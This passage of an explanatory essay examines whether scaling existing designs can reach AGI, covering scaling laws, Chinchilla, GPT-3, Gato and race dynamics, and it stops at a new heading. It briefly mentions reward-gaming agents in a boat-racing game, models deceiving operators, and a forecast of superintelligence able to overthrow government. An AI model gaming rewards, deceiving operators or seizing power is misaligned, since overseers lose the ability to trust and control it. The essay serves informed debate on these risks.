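# Is scale all that is needed for AGI, and can a field that believes so build it responsibly?

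## What the claim says and what would follow from it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI able to do most intellectual work as well as people. Some AI researchers think building one requires no further discovery, only more computing power and data for existing designs. The slogan for this view is "scale is all you need". Other researchers, including some who helped build the current designs, think an essential piece is still missing. The dispute matters outside computer science because, if the first group is right, it seems that AGI could arrive within years and any company with enough money could try to build it. The work of making it safe would then have to be finished before one of them succeeded.

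Definitions of AGI vary, and forecast dates depend heavily on which one is used. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the RAND Corporation, defines AGI as a system that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. (Language models wrote most of the review's text; the human authors directed, checked and revised it.) It reports that in a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

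### How developers make a model

Most of the argument concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Such a model is a network of simple units, and its parameters are the numbers that set how strongly the units act on one another. OpenAI's GPT-2 had 1.5 billion of them and its successor GPT-3 had 175 billion, according to Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*. (The news site shares its name with the transformer, the network design that Google researchers introduced in 2017 and that today's language models use.)

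Training starts with pretraining, in which the model reads an enormous amount of text and predicts each next piece. After every attempt, the training program adjusts the parameters slightly to make the correct continuation more likely. The loss measures the remaining error. *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay prompted by GPT-3 in 2020, describes how a model's abilities improve as its loss, measured in bits per character, falls. A program that guesses at random has a loss of 8 bits. One that has learned the frequencies of letters and spaces has a loss of about 5, and one that knows English words has a loss of 3 or 4. At around 2, the sentences begin to make sense. People score about 0.7. When the loss is already low, a tiny reduction can reflect a substantial improvement. For example, a model that always picks the right pronoun for a woman called Janelle has a loss less than 0.02 bits per character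 lower than one that guesses. Believers in scale take this prediction task seriously because, on this argument, a model can only eliminate the last fractions of a bit by keeping track of who is alive, what freezes and what people want. Perplexity is 2 raised to the power of the loss in bits. A loss of 3 bits per character therefore gives a perplexity of 8, the uncertainty of someone choosing among eight equally likely characters.

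Developers then apply reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for success. At first, people rewarded the answers they liked. Increasingly, developers train the model on tasks with checkable results, such as code or mathematical proofs, and a program marks the answers. This training has helped produce reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Transformer credits this kind of training with much of the recent progress in reasoning, coding and computer use, but adds that most of a model's knowledge still comes from pretraining.

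Compute is the amount of calculation all this takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). A developer can use it for more parameters, more text, more practice, or more thinking time for the finished model, and people call all of these "scaling". The well-known scaling laws, fitted formulas that predict loss from model size, data and compute, cover only pretraining. Sarma and colleagues observe that it is unclear how a given drop in loss translates into general intelligence.

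### Three versions of the claim

The strict version of the claim is that the same model design and training objective will reach AGI if developers only add parameters, data and compute. *The Scaling Hypothesis* calls this the strong scaling hypothesis, under which a design that scales will show ever more sophisticated behaviour in larger networks because such behaviour is the easiest way to do well on all the data. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026), a paper critical of the idea, says it assumes that the structure of general intelligence already lies in the statistical regularities of large and varied datasets, where a big enough model will find it. The paper grants that scale has been "triumphant" at widening the range of tasks a system covers, but objects that the result is "broader narrow intelligence", a system whose structure stays fixed and whose settings people still have to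 choose. How strong this objection is depends on how AGI is defined. By RAND's test, a system that covers enough tasks to do most paid work is AGI, even if it never changes its own structure.

A loss that stopped falling as compute rose would refute the strict version quickly. The case is harder to judge if the loss keeps falling while skill at unfamiliar tasks stalls. Sarma and colleagues would look for such a stall in training runs that cost $10 billion or more, by testing causal inference, long multistep problems and reasoning about unfamiliar material. They admit that designing tests to tell real generalisation from clever interpolation is an unsolved problem. A change of training objective that soon produced an ability larger models had failed to acquire would also count against the strict version.

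The broad version of the claim is that known families of methods will reach AGI if developers scale them up and combine them with ordinary engineering. Much of the expert disagreement is about this version. Yann LeCun said, while he was Meta's chief AI scientist, "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs". That sentence denies only the strict version. But his new company is betting on a different architecture, one that predicts abstract states of the world instead of words, which suggests he also doubts that language models plus engineering will be enough. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, one of the largest efforts to test the broad version, is close to evenly split on it. He thinks existing techniques might scale to AGI "with some innovation" and puts the chance that one or two big ideas are still missing at roughly 50 percent.

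The broad version is difficult to refute, since almost any success can be described afterwards as a known method plus engineering. Its proponents can make it testable by listing the methods beforehand. If no listed method produced a particular ability even as compute grew by several orders of magnitude (factors of ten), and an unlisted method then did, that would be evidence against the claim. One candidate is the ability to learn on the job from little experience. A teenager learns to drive in about fifty hours, whereas Waymo's driving system, as Transformer points out, has covered more than 200 million miles on roads and billions in simulation. Language models stop learning in this sense when developers freeze their parameters at the end of training.

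In an indirect version of the claim, scaled-up models need not be AGI themselves, only good enough at AI research to find whatever is missing. Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind scientist who now heads Convergent Research, says a model "might invent a way to solve continual learning, because it's a researcher". He doubts that this will happen soon, because the model would have to step outside the methods that produced it. It would support his doubt if AI systems did more and more of a laboratory's research but produced only refinements, with no rise in the pace of new ideas.

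People switch between these versions, and refuting one may not affect a forecast based on another. Sarma and colleagues name Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, as the prime example of a "scaling maximalist". But the mechanism they attribute to him is a feedback loop in which models skilled at programming and research build their own successors, which is much closer to the indirect version than to the strict one.

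### From the claim to a race

Put as a chain, the argument that starts from scale and ends in danger runs as follows.

1. Known designs suffice for AGI.
2. Compute keeps growing fast enough to supply what those designs need.
3. So AGI is near.
4. Alignment, the work of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend, is unfinished.
5. Several well-funded developers know all this.
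6. So each is tempted to cut its safety effort, for fear that another will get there first.

Steps 1 to 5 are empirical, though step 5 concerns what developers believe. Only step 6 is about incentives, and the competition it describes is called a race.

The move from the first two steps to the third leaves out how much more compute AGI would take. *The Scaling Hypothesis* mentions, among its reasons for doubt, algorithms that solve AI in theory but require "computers bigger than the universe". A design can suffice in that sense and have no practical importance. According to Sarma and colleagues, training compute for the leading models has grown four- to sixfold a year since 2010, or one order of magnitude every 15 to 20 months. If AGI needs three more orders of magnitude, that pace would get there in four or five years. If it needs ten, the pace would have to hold for 13 to 17 years and end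 in training runs ten billion times larger than today's, unless better algorithms reduced the compute required. *Injecting some numbers into the AGI debate* (2022) granted for the sake of argument that scale was all anyone needed, and still found significant uncertainty about how much. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) raises the same difficulty about getting from AGI to superintelligence, where the central question is perhaps whether money, technology and natural resources can keep growing for long enough.

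So one can accept the claim about designs and reject the claim about dates, or the reverse. *New Paradigms Won't Save You* supposes that language models will never be AGI and asks how long a replacement would take. It uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something that has lasted *t* years will probably last about *t* more. In the rule's usual mathematical form, the chance of waiting more than another *s* years is *t*/(*t* + *s*). The transformer is nine years old, so the chance of an equally large advance within three years is 1 − 9/12, or 25 percent. For an advance as large as deep learning, which the essay dates to 2010, the chance reaches 25 percent at about five years. These estimates are weak, because a single interval is poor evidence for a rate and the formula ignores how hard the problem is. The essay's point about hardware is stronger. Most of the five years between the transformer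 and ChatGPT were spent on scaling up, and a new design could use the data centres that already exist.

*Foom & Doom 1* goes much further. It estimates that a different kind of AI might need only 0 to 30 person-years of research to go from seemingly irrelevant to superintelligent, a belief the post calls unusual. If that is even roughly right, it would be little comfort if language models failed to reach AGI, because the next approach would give far less warning.

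The incentive to hurry, the last step in the chain, depends even less on the strict version of the claim, because a developer who thinks a rival may be close to AGI has a reason to hurry whether or not the rival is close. Sarma and colleagues similarly argue that firms may be investing heavily without having concluded that AGI is imminent, because falling behind a competitor that reached it would be catastrophic.

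### Time left and time needed

Safety depends on whether there is enough time before AGI to do adequate safety work. If there is, developers can finish the work without special measures. If there isn't, someone will be able to build AGI before anyone knows how to make it safe.

Both lengths are uncertain, and even a late median date can leave a serious chance of running out of time. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) interviewed two forecasters who disagree about how fast AI will progress. Ege Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, but he sees about a 20 percent chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029, a burst of progress that would produce AIs more competent than any human expert. Daniel Kokotajlo puts that chance above 50 percent. If safety work takes until 2029, even Erdil's estimate implies about a one in five chance that it will finish too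 late.

The time needed is the harder of the two to estimate, because nobody has found a solution yet. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano, who once led alignment at OpenAI and recently joined its board, speaks as a private citizen. He sees a one in three chance, if nothing slows down, of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year, and thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control it. His estimates imply a shortage of time, though they are one well-placed person's judgements, and several approaches together might do better than any one of them.

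Marblestone suspects that language models are easier to align than systems that learn entirely from their own experience, because pretraining on human writing gives them something close to ordinary human values. A reward-driven learner doesn't start with those values. In an early OpenAI experiment described in Transformer, agents in a boat-racing game learned to circle and collect points instead of finishing the race. If the strict version fails and the field has to turn to such learners, it may have more years before AGI arrives but also need more years to work on alignment.

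A field can close the gap between the time left and the time alignment needs by doing more alignment work or by slowing AI down. Herd and cousin_it (2026), in *How should we split focus between aligning AI vs. slowing it down?*, debate which of these should get money and effort. More alignment work shortens the time needed only up to a point, because some of it has to happen in sequence and some has to wait for results. Past that point, a field that is short of time can act responsibly only by waiting. The mild form of waiting is pacing, in which developers slow their capability gains, without stopping development, so that safety work can keep up.

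If one developer waits while the others carry on, the delay adds little to the time left. According to Patel, Christiano wants the laboratories to pause algorithmic progress until they can protect their models and research secrets, because after a theft they could no longer risk slowing down, even if they saw their own systems going wrong.

### Four tests of responsible conduct

Every laboratory says it takes safety seriously, so the statement alone is not very informative. The answers to four questions are more informative. Has the laboratory stated the conditions under which it will go ahead? Can it show evidence that it has met them? Will it stop when stopping is against its interests? Can anyone outside the laboratory verify the answers?

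The developer has to set the conditions before it has the results, or it can fit them to whatever it has built. The conditions also have to be specific enough that people can tell when they haven't been met, and "We will proceed when it is safe" is too vague for that. Sarma and colleagues give governments similar advice. They recommend reassessment triggers that anyone can observe, such as AI systems completing multiweek software projects alone, or AI substantially automating more than half of AI research.

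Evidence has to be relevant to the specific condition. If the condition is that a model will not deceive its operators, a high score on a general benchmark does not show that the condition is met, and neither does a lack of known incidents where nobody has looked for them. A developer's willingness to stop can be observed only when it has something to lose by stopping, such as a launch date, revenue or a lead over a rival. Delaying a product that was not ready anyway does not show what the developer would do under pressure.

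Outside verification is the hardest of the four to arrange. Sarma and colleagues want sustained funding for capability evaluation outside the frontier laboratories, the companies that train the most capable models. They consider how much AI is speeding up AI research to be the indicator most relevant to sudden gains, but they acknowledge that the laboratories have the best information about it and competitive reasons not to share it. Outsiders who had to infer the speedup from indirect signals would do far worse. An evaluator therefore needs access to the laboratory's information as well as independence, and at present only the laboratory being evaluated can grant that access.

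## GPT-3 and Gato: how the claim arose, 2020–2022

In 2020 few AI researchers believed that larger versions of existing networks would lead to AGI, but some of those few worked at OpenAI. In the first half of that year they published a formula for predicting how much a network would improve with size, and then described GPT-3, a network large enough to test it. Two years later a senior researcher at DeepMind, which had until then preferred a different route, declared that scaling was all that remained to be done.

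### The first scaling laws

At OpenAI, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers with anything from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens of text. A token is the piece of text that a model reads or predicts in one step, on average about 0.7 of a word. They found that the loss follows a power law, which means that multiplying the compute by a given factor always shrinks the loss by the same proportion. If the developer picks the best model size for each budget, the law is

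*L* = (*C*₀ / *C*)^0.05

where *L* is the loss, *C* is the compute, and *C*₀ is a constant that depends on the text and on how the developer cuts it into tokens.

Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89, which cuts the remaining loss by about 11 percent. To halve the loss, a developer needs 2^20 times the compute, or about a million times as much. The returns diminish steeply but predictably, so a laboratory can use small, cheap runs to predict the loss of a large, expensive one.

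The law held across eight orders of magnitude of compute. Kaplan and colleagues could vary the network's ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 with only a slight effect on the loss. This was encouraging for believers in scale, since it suggested that clever design mattered little compared with a bigger budget. But nearly all the networks were transformers, so the experiments couldn't rule out that a very different design would do better. Kaplan and colleagues also expected the curve to flatten eventually, though they saw no sign of it yet.

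"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" used its fitted curves to recommend that a developer with ten times the compute make the model about 5.5 times larger and train it on only 1.8 times as much text. Developers followed this advice. Over the next two years, the largest models grew from 175 billion to 530 billion parameters, while training text stayed at around 300 billion tokens.

### Chinchilla

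The advice turned out to be wrong. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models at DeepMind and concluded that developers should increase parameters and text in equal proportion, at roughly 20 tokens per parameter. One of their three methods was to fit a formula with separate terms for the two:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

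Here *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because what a person will write next is never fully predictable. The second term is the loss added by having a finite network, and the third is the loss added by having a finite amount of text. The fitted values were *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4, α = 0.34, *B* = 410.7 and β = 0.28. Loss is measured in nats per token (one nat is 1.44 bits).

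GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens. Its size term is 406.4/(1.75 × 10¹¹)^0.34 = 0.061 and its text term is 410.7/(3 × 10¹¹)^0.28 = 0.251. Adding the constant 1.69 gives a total loss of 2.00. About 80 percent of the loss that further scaling could have removed therefore came from having too little text.

To test their conclusion, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. They compared it with Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model that had used about the same compute. The table applies the formula to all three models and estimates compute at the usual six operations per parameter per token. The last column uses corrected constants from 2024.

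| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Size term | Text term | Loss, 2022 constants | Loss, 2024 constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.2 × 10²³ | 0.061 | 0.251 | 2.00 | 2.01 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.99 | 2.00 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²³ | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 | 1.97 |

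Gopher has 60 percent more parameters than GPT-3 and gains almost nothing from them. By the 2022 constants, even an infinitely large network would have stopped at 1.94 if it had only 300 billion tokens to learn from, and Chinchilla got there with a quarter of Gopher's parameters. (The constants come from DeepMind's text, so the GPT-3 row is an estimate for a network of that size trained on that text. OpenAI's own measurements are on a different scale.)

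Chinchilla beat Gopher, scoring 67.6 percent to 60.0 on MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects. Not all of the improvement came from the better balance between model size and training data, because DeepMind had also switched to a better optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the parameters during training. Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledged that they had only two comparable training runs at that scale.

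Kaplan and colleagues had used one training schedule for all their models, whatever the length of training, and Hoffmann and colleagues say this helped bias the earlier advice towards larger models. A training program makes smaller and smaller adjustments as a run approaches its planned end, so a long run interrupted halfway looks worse than a run that was planned to be short. Most of Kaplan's models were also very small, and Hoffmann and colleagues found that projections from small models differ from those made from larger ones. The field followed the earlier advice for two years and misallocated its largest training budgets, even though the law behind that advice had held across eight orders of magnitude.

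Chinchilla's numbers also needed correcting. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered the data for about 240 of the training runs from the positions and colours of the dots in a published chart. The published constants did not fit this data, partly because the exponent for training text had been rounded from 0.2849 to 0.28, and partly because DeepMind's fitting program had stopped too early, which the DeepMind researchers confirmed. The original confidence intervals were so narrow that they would have required about 600,000 training runs.

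The corrected values are *E* = 1.82, *A* = 482, α = 0.348, *B* = 2,085 and β = 0.366. They strengthen the main advice, because they imply about 20 tokens per parameter, whereas the original constants implied about 70, in conflict with DeepMind's other two methods. But they also raise the estimate of the loss that scale cannot remove, and lower the estimate of GPT-3's removable loss from 0.31 in the 2022 fit to 0.19. The fits are still disputed, and *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) reports systematic biases in another of the three methods.

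The rule of 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but it doesn't account for the cost of running the model afterwards. A company with many users saves money by training a smaller model for longer. Meta reportedly trained the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, more than ten times the Chinchilla amount, according to *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024).

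### What GPT-3 could do

OpenAI announced GPT-3 in May 2020, four months after Kaplan's paper. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes a model with almost the same design as GPT-2 and the same training objective, but with over 100 times as many parameters and much more training text. Training it was about as close to a direct test of the strict version of the claim as anyone had run. The loss kept following the power law through a further hundredfold increase in compute, with only small deviations.

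More surprisingly, GPT-3 could pick up a task from examples in its prompt. Until then, developers who wanted a model to do something new usually trained it further on thousands of worked cases. A user could give GPT-3 between 10 and 100 examples, and it would continue the pattern without any change to its parameters. Researchers call this few-shot learning. According to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), the ability to do tasks a model had not been trained on, with few or no examples, was "mostly absent" in GPT-2. On a set of factual questions called Natural Questions, GPT-2 answered 4 percent correctly, while GPT-3 answered 15 percent with no examples and 30 percent with examples.

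Some of the tests used tasks unlikely to appear in the training text. GPT-3 could rarely remove random punctuation from inside words without examples, but with them it succeeded 67 percent of the time. It also used invented words in sentences after being given their definitions. Readers could tell its short news articles from human ones only 52 percent of the time, barely better than guessing. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), a summary of a discussion among researchers, reports that participants found it remarkable that such abilities came merely from scaling up the model and its data.

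GPT-3 also had odd gaps in its abilities. It could not spell a word backwards, did little better than chance at judging whether two sentences used a word in the same sense, and had trouble with questions such as whether cheese melts in a fridge. Brown and colleagues were also unsure whether the model learned new tasks from the examples or only recognised tasks it had met in training. They suspected that the answer varied by task, with word puzzles closer to new learning and translation closer to recognition.

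"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners", the 2020 paper that introduced GPT-3, did not endorse the strict version of the claim. It said that scaling up pure prediction "is likely to hit limits" and that developers would probably have to add something else, such as reinforcement learning, objectives learned from people, or images. Kaplan, Dario Amodei and Ilya Sutskever, then among the strongest believers in scale, co-wrote it, so even they favored the broad version. Reasoning models later used reinforcement learning, one of the additions the paper had listed.

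### Predicting loss is not predicting abilities

Arithmetic best shows the gap between loss and ability. Brown and colleagues trained eight models of different sizes on the same number of tokens. The second largest, with 13 billion parameters, solved two-digit additions and subtractions about half the time and every other kind of arithmetic problem less than 10 percent of the time. The full GPT-3 solved all the two-digit additions and 80 percent of the three-digit ones. It used about 13 times as much compute, for which Kaplan's law predicts a loss only 12 percent lower, and nobody could have predicted the improvement in arithmetic from that figure.

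Part of the jump comes from the scoring, which counted an answer only if every digit was correct. A model that gets each digit of a three-digit answer right 45 percent of the time gets the whole answer right 9 percent of the time. At 93 percent per digit, it gets the whole answer right 80 percent of the time. Steady improvement per digit can therefore look like an abrupt jump in the score. But this doesn't help forecasters much, because they can't infer per-digit accuracy from the loss either, and users need the whole answer.

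Exam scores were also hard to predict. The formula predicts almost the same loss for GPT-3 and Gopher, yet Gopher scored 16 points higher on MMLU. Different training text probably explains much of this gap, so two models with equal compute and similar predicted loss can still differ greatly in what they know. In 2021, competitive forecasters predicted that the best MMLU score would be 57 percent by June 2022 and 63 percent by June 2023, but Chinchilla passed both figures in March 2022.

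In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, the essayist Gwern Branwen calculated that if the trend continued for another thousandfold increase in compute, the loss would fall from 1.73 to about 1.24. In a short dialogue, Branwen answered "I don't know" to the question of what such a model would be able to do, and "Not that I know of" to the question of whether anyone knew.

One number behind that passage is in the wrong unit. Branwen put GPT-2's loss at about 3.3 and concluded that GPT-3 had halved it, but 3.3 is in bits, while GPT-3's 1.73 is in nats. In nats, GPT-2's loss was about 2.3, so the loss fell by about a quarter. If anything, this makes the question harder, because an even smaller change in loss accompanied the same change in abilities.

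For safety, this gap means that a laboratory can predict the loss of its next model before training it, but not which dangerous abilities the model will have, so it has to test for them afterwards. Any limit on AI that regulators or laboratories define by perplexity has the same weakness, because perplexity is the loss in another form.

### Branwen's argument

Branwen, who did not work for OpenAI, went much further in the essay than OpenAI's papers did, arguing that GPT-3 was evidence for the strong scaling hypothesis and that the rest of the field was failing to notice.

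The first part of the case explains why bigger networks should generalise and not just memorise more. Branwen pictures a large network as containing a vast number of smaller sub-models, each a different way of predicting the text. Sub-models that memorise are the quickest to learn, so they do well early in training. With a small network or little data, training ends at that stage. With enough varied text, memorising stops being effective. A table of sums can take less space than a procedure for addition if there are only some tens of thousands of sums, but no table can hold every sum on the internet. At some point the simplest sub-model that still predicts the text is one that does addition. Similarly, if the text contains thousands of slightly different tasks, the simplest solution is a general method for learning tasks from context, which would account for GPT-3's few-shot learning. On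 this view GPT-2 was too small, or hadn't trained for long enough, to develop such a method.

This is a good explanation of why abilities might appear late and suddenly, but in 2020 it was mostly conjecture, and Branwen presented it as a suggestion about a heavily debated question. The arithmetic results support it only in part. Brown and colleagues searched the training text for 2,000 of their three-digit additions and found just 17, so the model had not simply memorised the answers. It also made mistakes such as forgetting to carry a one, which suggests that it was attempting the calculation. But its accuracy fell from 100 percent on two-digit additions to about 10 percent on five-digit ones, whereas a person who can add slows down with longer numbers but doesn't fail nine times out of ten. GPT-3 seems to have learned something between a table of memorised answers and a general method for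 adding. Branwen blamed some of the failures on how OpenAI split numbers into tokens, which may well be right.

Branwen put the cost of training GPT-3 at about $5 million. The model used only twice the compute that OpenAI had estimated for AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 Go-playing program. Models with trillions of parameters might cost $10 million to $100 million, and a version 100 times larger might cost up to a hundredth as much as the Manhattan Project. These sums seemed absurd by the standards of machine learning but were small for governments and large companies. This part of the argument has held up very well. It depended only on the scaling trends having continued and much more money being available, not on a theory of intelligence.

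The third part concerned the experts. Through the 2010s, researchers had assured the public that brute force would not work and that AGI was far away. Branwen called these reassurances "meaningless" because the researchers "would make the same public statements if the scaling hypothesis were true or not". The reasoning about evidence is sound, since if someone is equally likely to say something whether or not it is true, their saying it isn't evidence either way. But the argument may have been unfair to the researchers. Branwen inferred their motives (protecting the status quo, staying respectable) from their tone and failed predictions, and some of them surely had reasons for their views.

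A company that needs investors to pay for its next training run would announce that scaling works whether or not it did. Branwen describes OpenAI as such a company, because it lacked a patron like Google and had to earn money for compute. Unlike such an announcement, a prediction that could have failed is informative. Branwen asked doubters which task, and which number, would change their minds, and it is worth asking believers the same question.

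### The overhang and the race

Andy Jones's 2020 post *Are we in an AI overhang?* described a hardware overhang, a situation in which people have had the means to build a transformative AI for some time but haven't done so because nobody realised it was possible. When somebody does realise, they can use all the accumulated hardware at once, so the resulting system is far more capable than anyone expected. Jones thought that GPT-3 might trigger projects 100 times larger at companies such as Google and Facebook within months.

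He also thought a model at 1,000 times GPT-3's scale might be able to design better algorithms and hardware, which is the indirect version of the claim. If a model at that scale was still not obviously a challenger to humans, he expected progress to slow to the pace of ordinary hardware improvement.

An overhang is dangerous because capabilities can jump with little warning. It also complicates any attempt to slow down, because if training pauses while chip production continues, hardware piles up and developers can catch up quickly when the pause ends. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, a May 2022 follow-up, Branwen made this point about funding delays, which he thought laboratories could make up later as long as hardware kept improving.

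Branwen disagreed with Jones and thought few organisations would change their research philosophy because of GPT-3, "much less kick off an 'arms race'". Google and DeepMind had the hardware, the budget and the people, but in his view they did not believe in scaling. DeepMind expected to build AGI module by module over another decade or two, using the brain as a guide. He wrote that the competitors lacked the courage of their convictions. Five months after GPT-3's announcement, he noted that nobody else had yet published a dense model with more than 17 billion parameters.

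For about two years, the outcome fell between the two forecasts. By March 2022 several competitors had built large models of their own. AI21 Labs had one slightly larger than GPT-3, DeepMind had Gopher, and Microsoft and Nvidia had one with 530 billion parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues were already writing of a "race to train larger and larger models". But none of these models had used even three times GPT-3's compute. Jones's hundredfold increase did not happen within months, and nine months after publishing his post he called it "shrill". At the growth rate that RAND's review reports for leading models, a hundredfold increase takes about three years.

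In spring 2022, Branwen predicted that the large companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to give the public direct access to their models. ChatGPT was released that November, and in a later note he calls the prediction his most important wrong one. He writes that ChatGPT's popularity was a "Sputnik moment" that panicked the large companies into dropping their restraint. In October 2025, he added the answer "Roughly, yes" to his 2020 question about whether GPT-3 would start an arms race.

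His account is plausible, but it is one observer's summary. The sizes of the models show that companies were competing, though they don't show that anyone cut safety effort to win. Still, the episode offers some evidence of how a race can begin. Branwen had assumed that conviction would stay scarce. OpenAI then published its methods and results, and a popular product made their value clear to everyone.

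### Gato

DeepMind meanwhile tried the same approach outside language. *A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna and colleagues, 2022) introduced Gato, a single 1.2-billion-parameter transformer trained on 604 tasks. It could play Atari games, caption images, chat, and stack blocks with a real robot arm.

Gato turned all its data into tokens. Text became a sequence of word pieces, and an image became a sequence of small square patches. A button press was already a whole number, and a continuous quantity, such as the force on a robot's joint, became one of 1,024 levels. Gato then learned to predict the next token, as a language model does, but its training counted only errors in predicting text and actions, not observations. To use Gato, the researchers usually gave it the start of a successful demonstration, then fed it what the camera or game showed and carried out the action it predicted.

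Gato learned by imitation rather than trial and error. In the simulated tasks it imitated records of specialist programs, most of them trained by reinforcement learning on a single task each. Gato therefore tested whether one network could hold hundreds of existing skills, and it mostly could. On more than 450 of the tasks it reached at least half of the expert's score, counting random play as zero. It matched or beat the average person on 23 of 51 Atari games. On a benchmark in which a robot stacks blocks of unfamiliar shapes, it did about as well as a system built only for that task. Its conversation was often superficial or wrong.

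Reed and colleagues compared three sizes of Gato, from 79 million parameters to 1.2 billion, and found that performance improved consistently with size. Three sizes spanning a factor of 15 are weak evidence for a scaling law, compared with the eight sizes and thousandfold range of the GPT-3 experiments. But Gato was deliberately small because it had to control a robot in real time, and its training took just over 1 percent of GPT-3's compute. People who believed in scale could reasonably argue that the real experiment had not yet been done.

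### "The Game is Over"

Nando de Freitas, a research director at DeepMind and one of Gato's senior authors, made roughly that claim on Twitter in response to a sceptical article about Gato: "It's all about scale now! The Game is Over!"

The same post listed the remaining problems: making the models bigger, safer, more efficient and faster, and giving them smarter memory, more kinds of input and better data. He wrote that solving these problems was what would deliver AGI. When another researcher asked how far Gato was from passing a real Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation, he replied "Far still".

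The list changes the meaning of the slogan. Someone who holds the strict version needs only the first item. De Freitas was stating a generous form of the broad version, since nobody knew in 2022 whether "smarter memory" was ordinary engineering or an unsolved scientific problem. The list also includes "safer" as something to work out along the way. Many sceptics could have accepted the whole list and disagreed only about whether to call it scaling.

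A more serious objection came from Gato's own results. If scale was to produce general intelligence, learning many tasks should make the next one easier to learn. Reed and colleagues tested this by holding back four tasks, training smaller versions of Gato on different mixtures of the remaining data, and then training each version a little further on one of the held-back tasks.

On two tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and assembling parts with a simulated robot arm, the version trained on all the data did best. But the benefit came from other control tasks. Pretraining on text and images alone made no difference to the first task and worsened performance on the second. On the third task, collecting apples in a 3D maze, pretraining on all the data brought no visible gain over pretraining on data from the same family of mazes. On the fourth, the Atari game Boxing, a network trained from scratch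 did better than any of the pretrained ones. The researchers suggested that the game looked too different from Gato's training data.

Gato did much better on a further test. Its stacking data had only shown a red block being placed on a blue one. The researchers collected 500 demonstrations, less than three hours' worth, of a person placing blue on green instead, and trained the full-sized Gato on these and some simulated examples. It succeeded 60 percent of the time, while a network trained only on the new demonstrations succeeded once in 200 attempts. So Gato did transfer what it had learned, but mainly between very similar tasks. There was little sign that training on text made it better at robotics, or that training on robotics made it better at games.

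Training on many domains did not even clearly improve Gato's performance within a single one. A second network with the same design and size, trained only on Atari, beat the average person on 44 games, while Gato did so on 23. Reed and colleagues took this as a sign that a larger Gato would do better, assuming that Gato had been limited by its capacity. They may be right, but scale would then be a way for a network to hold more skills side by side, which is less than the claim requires.

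Gato also did not show the ability that had made GPT-3 remarkable, which was learning a new task from examples in its prompt. It could attend to only 1,024 tokens at a time, too few for an informative demonstration, so the researchers had to retrain it for each new task. *REGENT* (2024) reports that Gato struggled with an unseen Atari game even after further training, and that JAT, an open-source version of Gato, had similar problems. REGENT's own agent, which looks up relevant examples while it acts, outperformed JAT with fewer parameters and about a tenth of the training data. At this scale, changing the method helped more than increasing the size. Gato was too small to show whether that would still hold at 100 times the size.

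### What became of the approach

DeepMind applied Gato's training procedure to robotics. *RoboCat* (2023) describes an agent that learned 253 tasks on several kinds of robot arm, real and simulated. It could learn a new task with 100 to 1,000 human demonstrations, then generate more practice data for its next round of training. RoboCat succeeded, but at a narrower goal than Gato's, because DeepMind did not try to make it handle text and games as well as robots.

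Branwen had expected more. In the 2022 follow-up he thought a second Gato should be able to write code, hold conversations, fill in web forms, play games and control robots, though he was unsure whether it would generalise remarkably and allowed that in two years there might be nothing. He correctly predicted that after Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM, developers would stop adding parameters to dense models and instead train them on more text, which followed from Chinchilla. He was also right that automated theorem proving might be close to a breakthrough. He expected the ability to keep learning after training to arrive naturally with scale, but later noted that nobody yet uses it in practice.

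DeepMind never published a second, much larger Gato, so nobody found out whether greater size would have produced transfer between very different tasks. According to Branwen, the research ended because of ChatGPT. Google merged its two AI laboratories and directed DeepMind to build a competing language model, Gemini. No other source confirms that this was why the research ended. The laboratories put their compute into language models and trained those to act, and some of Gato's ideas returned only much later, in models that handle images and control robots.

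## Reasoning models and the ARC tests: was scale enough?

For about two years after ChatGPT's release, AI laboratories improved their language models mainly by making pretraining runs larger. In late 2024 the newest runs brought smaller gains than the companies had hoped for, and developers turned to reasoning models, which learn by practising on problems with checkable answers. This shift can be seen as the end of scaling or as scaling applied to something new, and a series of puzzles called ARC helps to decide between the two. The AI researcher François Chollet, who doubted that large language models would lead to AGI, designed the puzzles so that memorised skill would be of little help.

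### The disappointing runs

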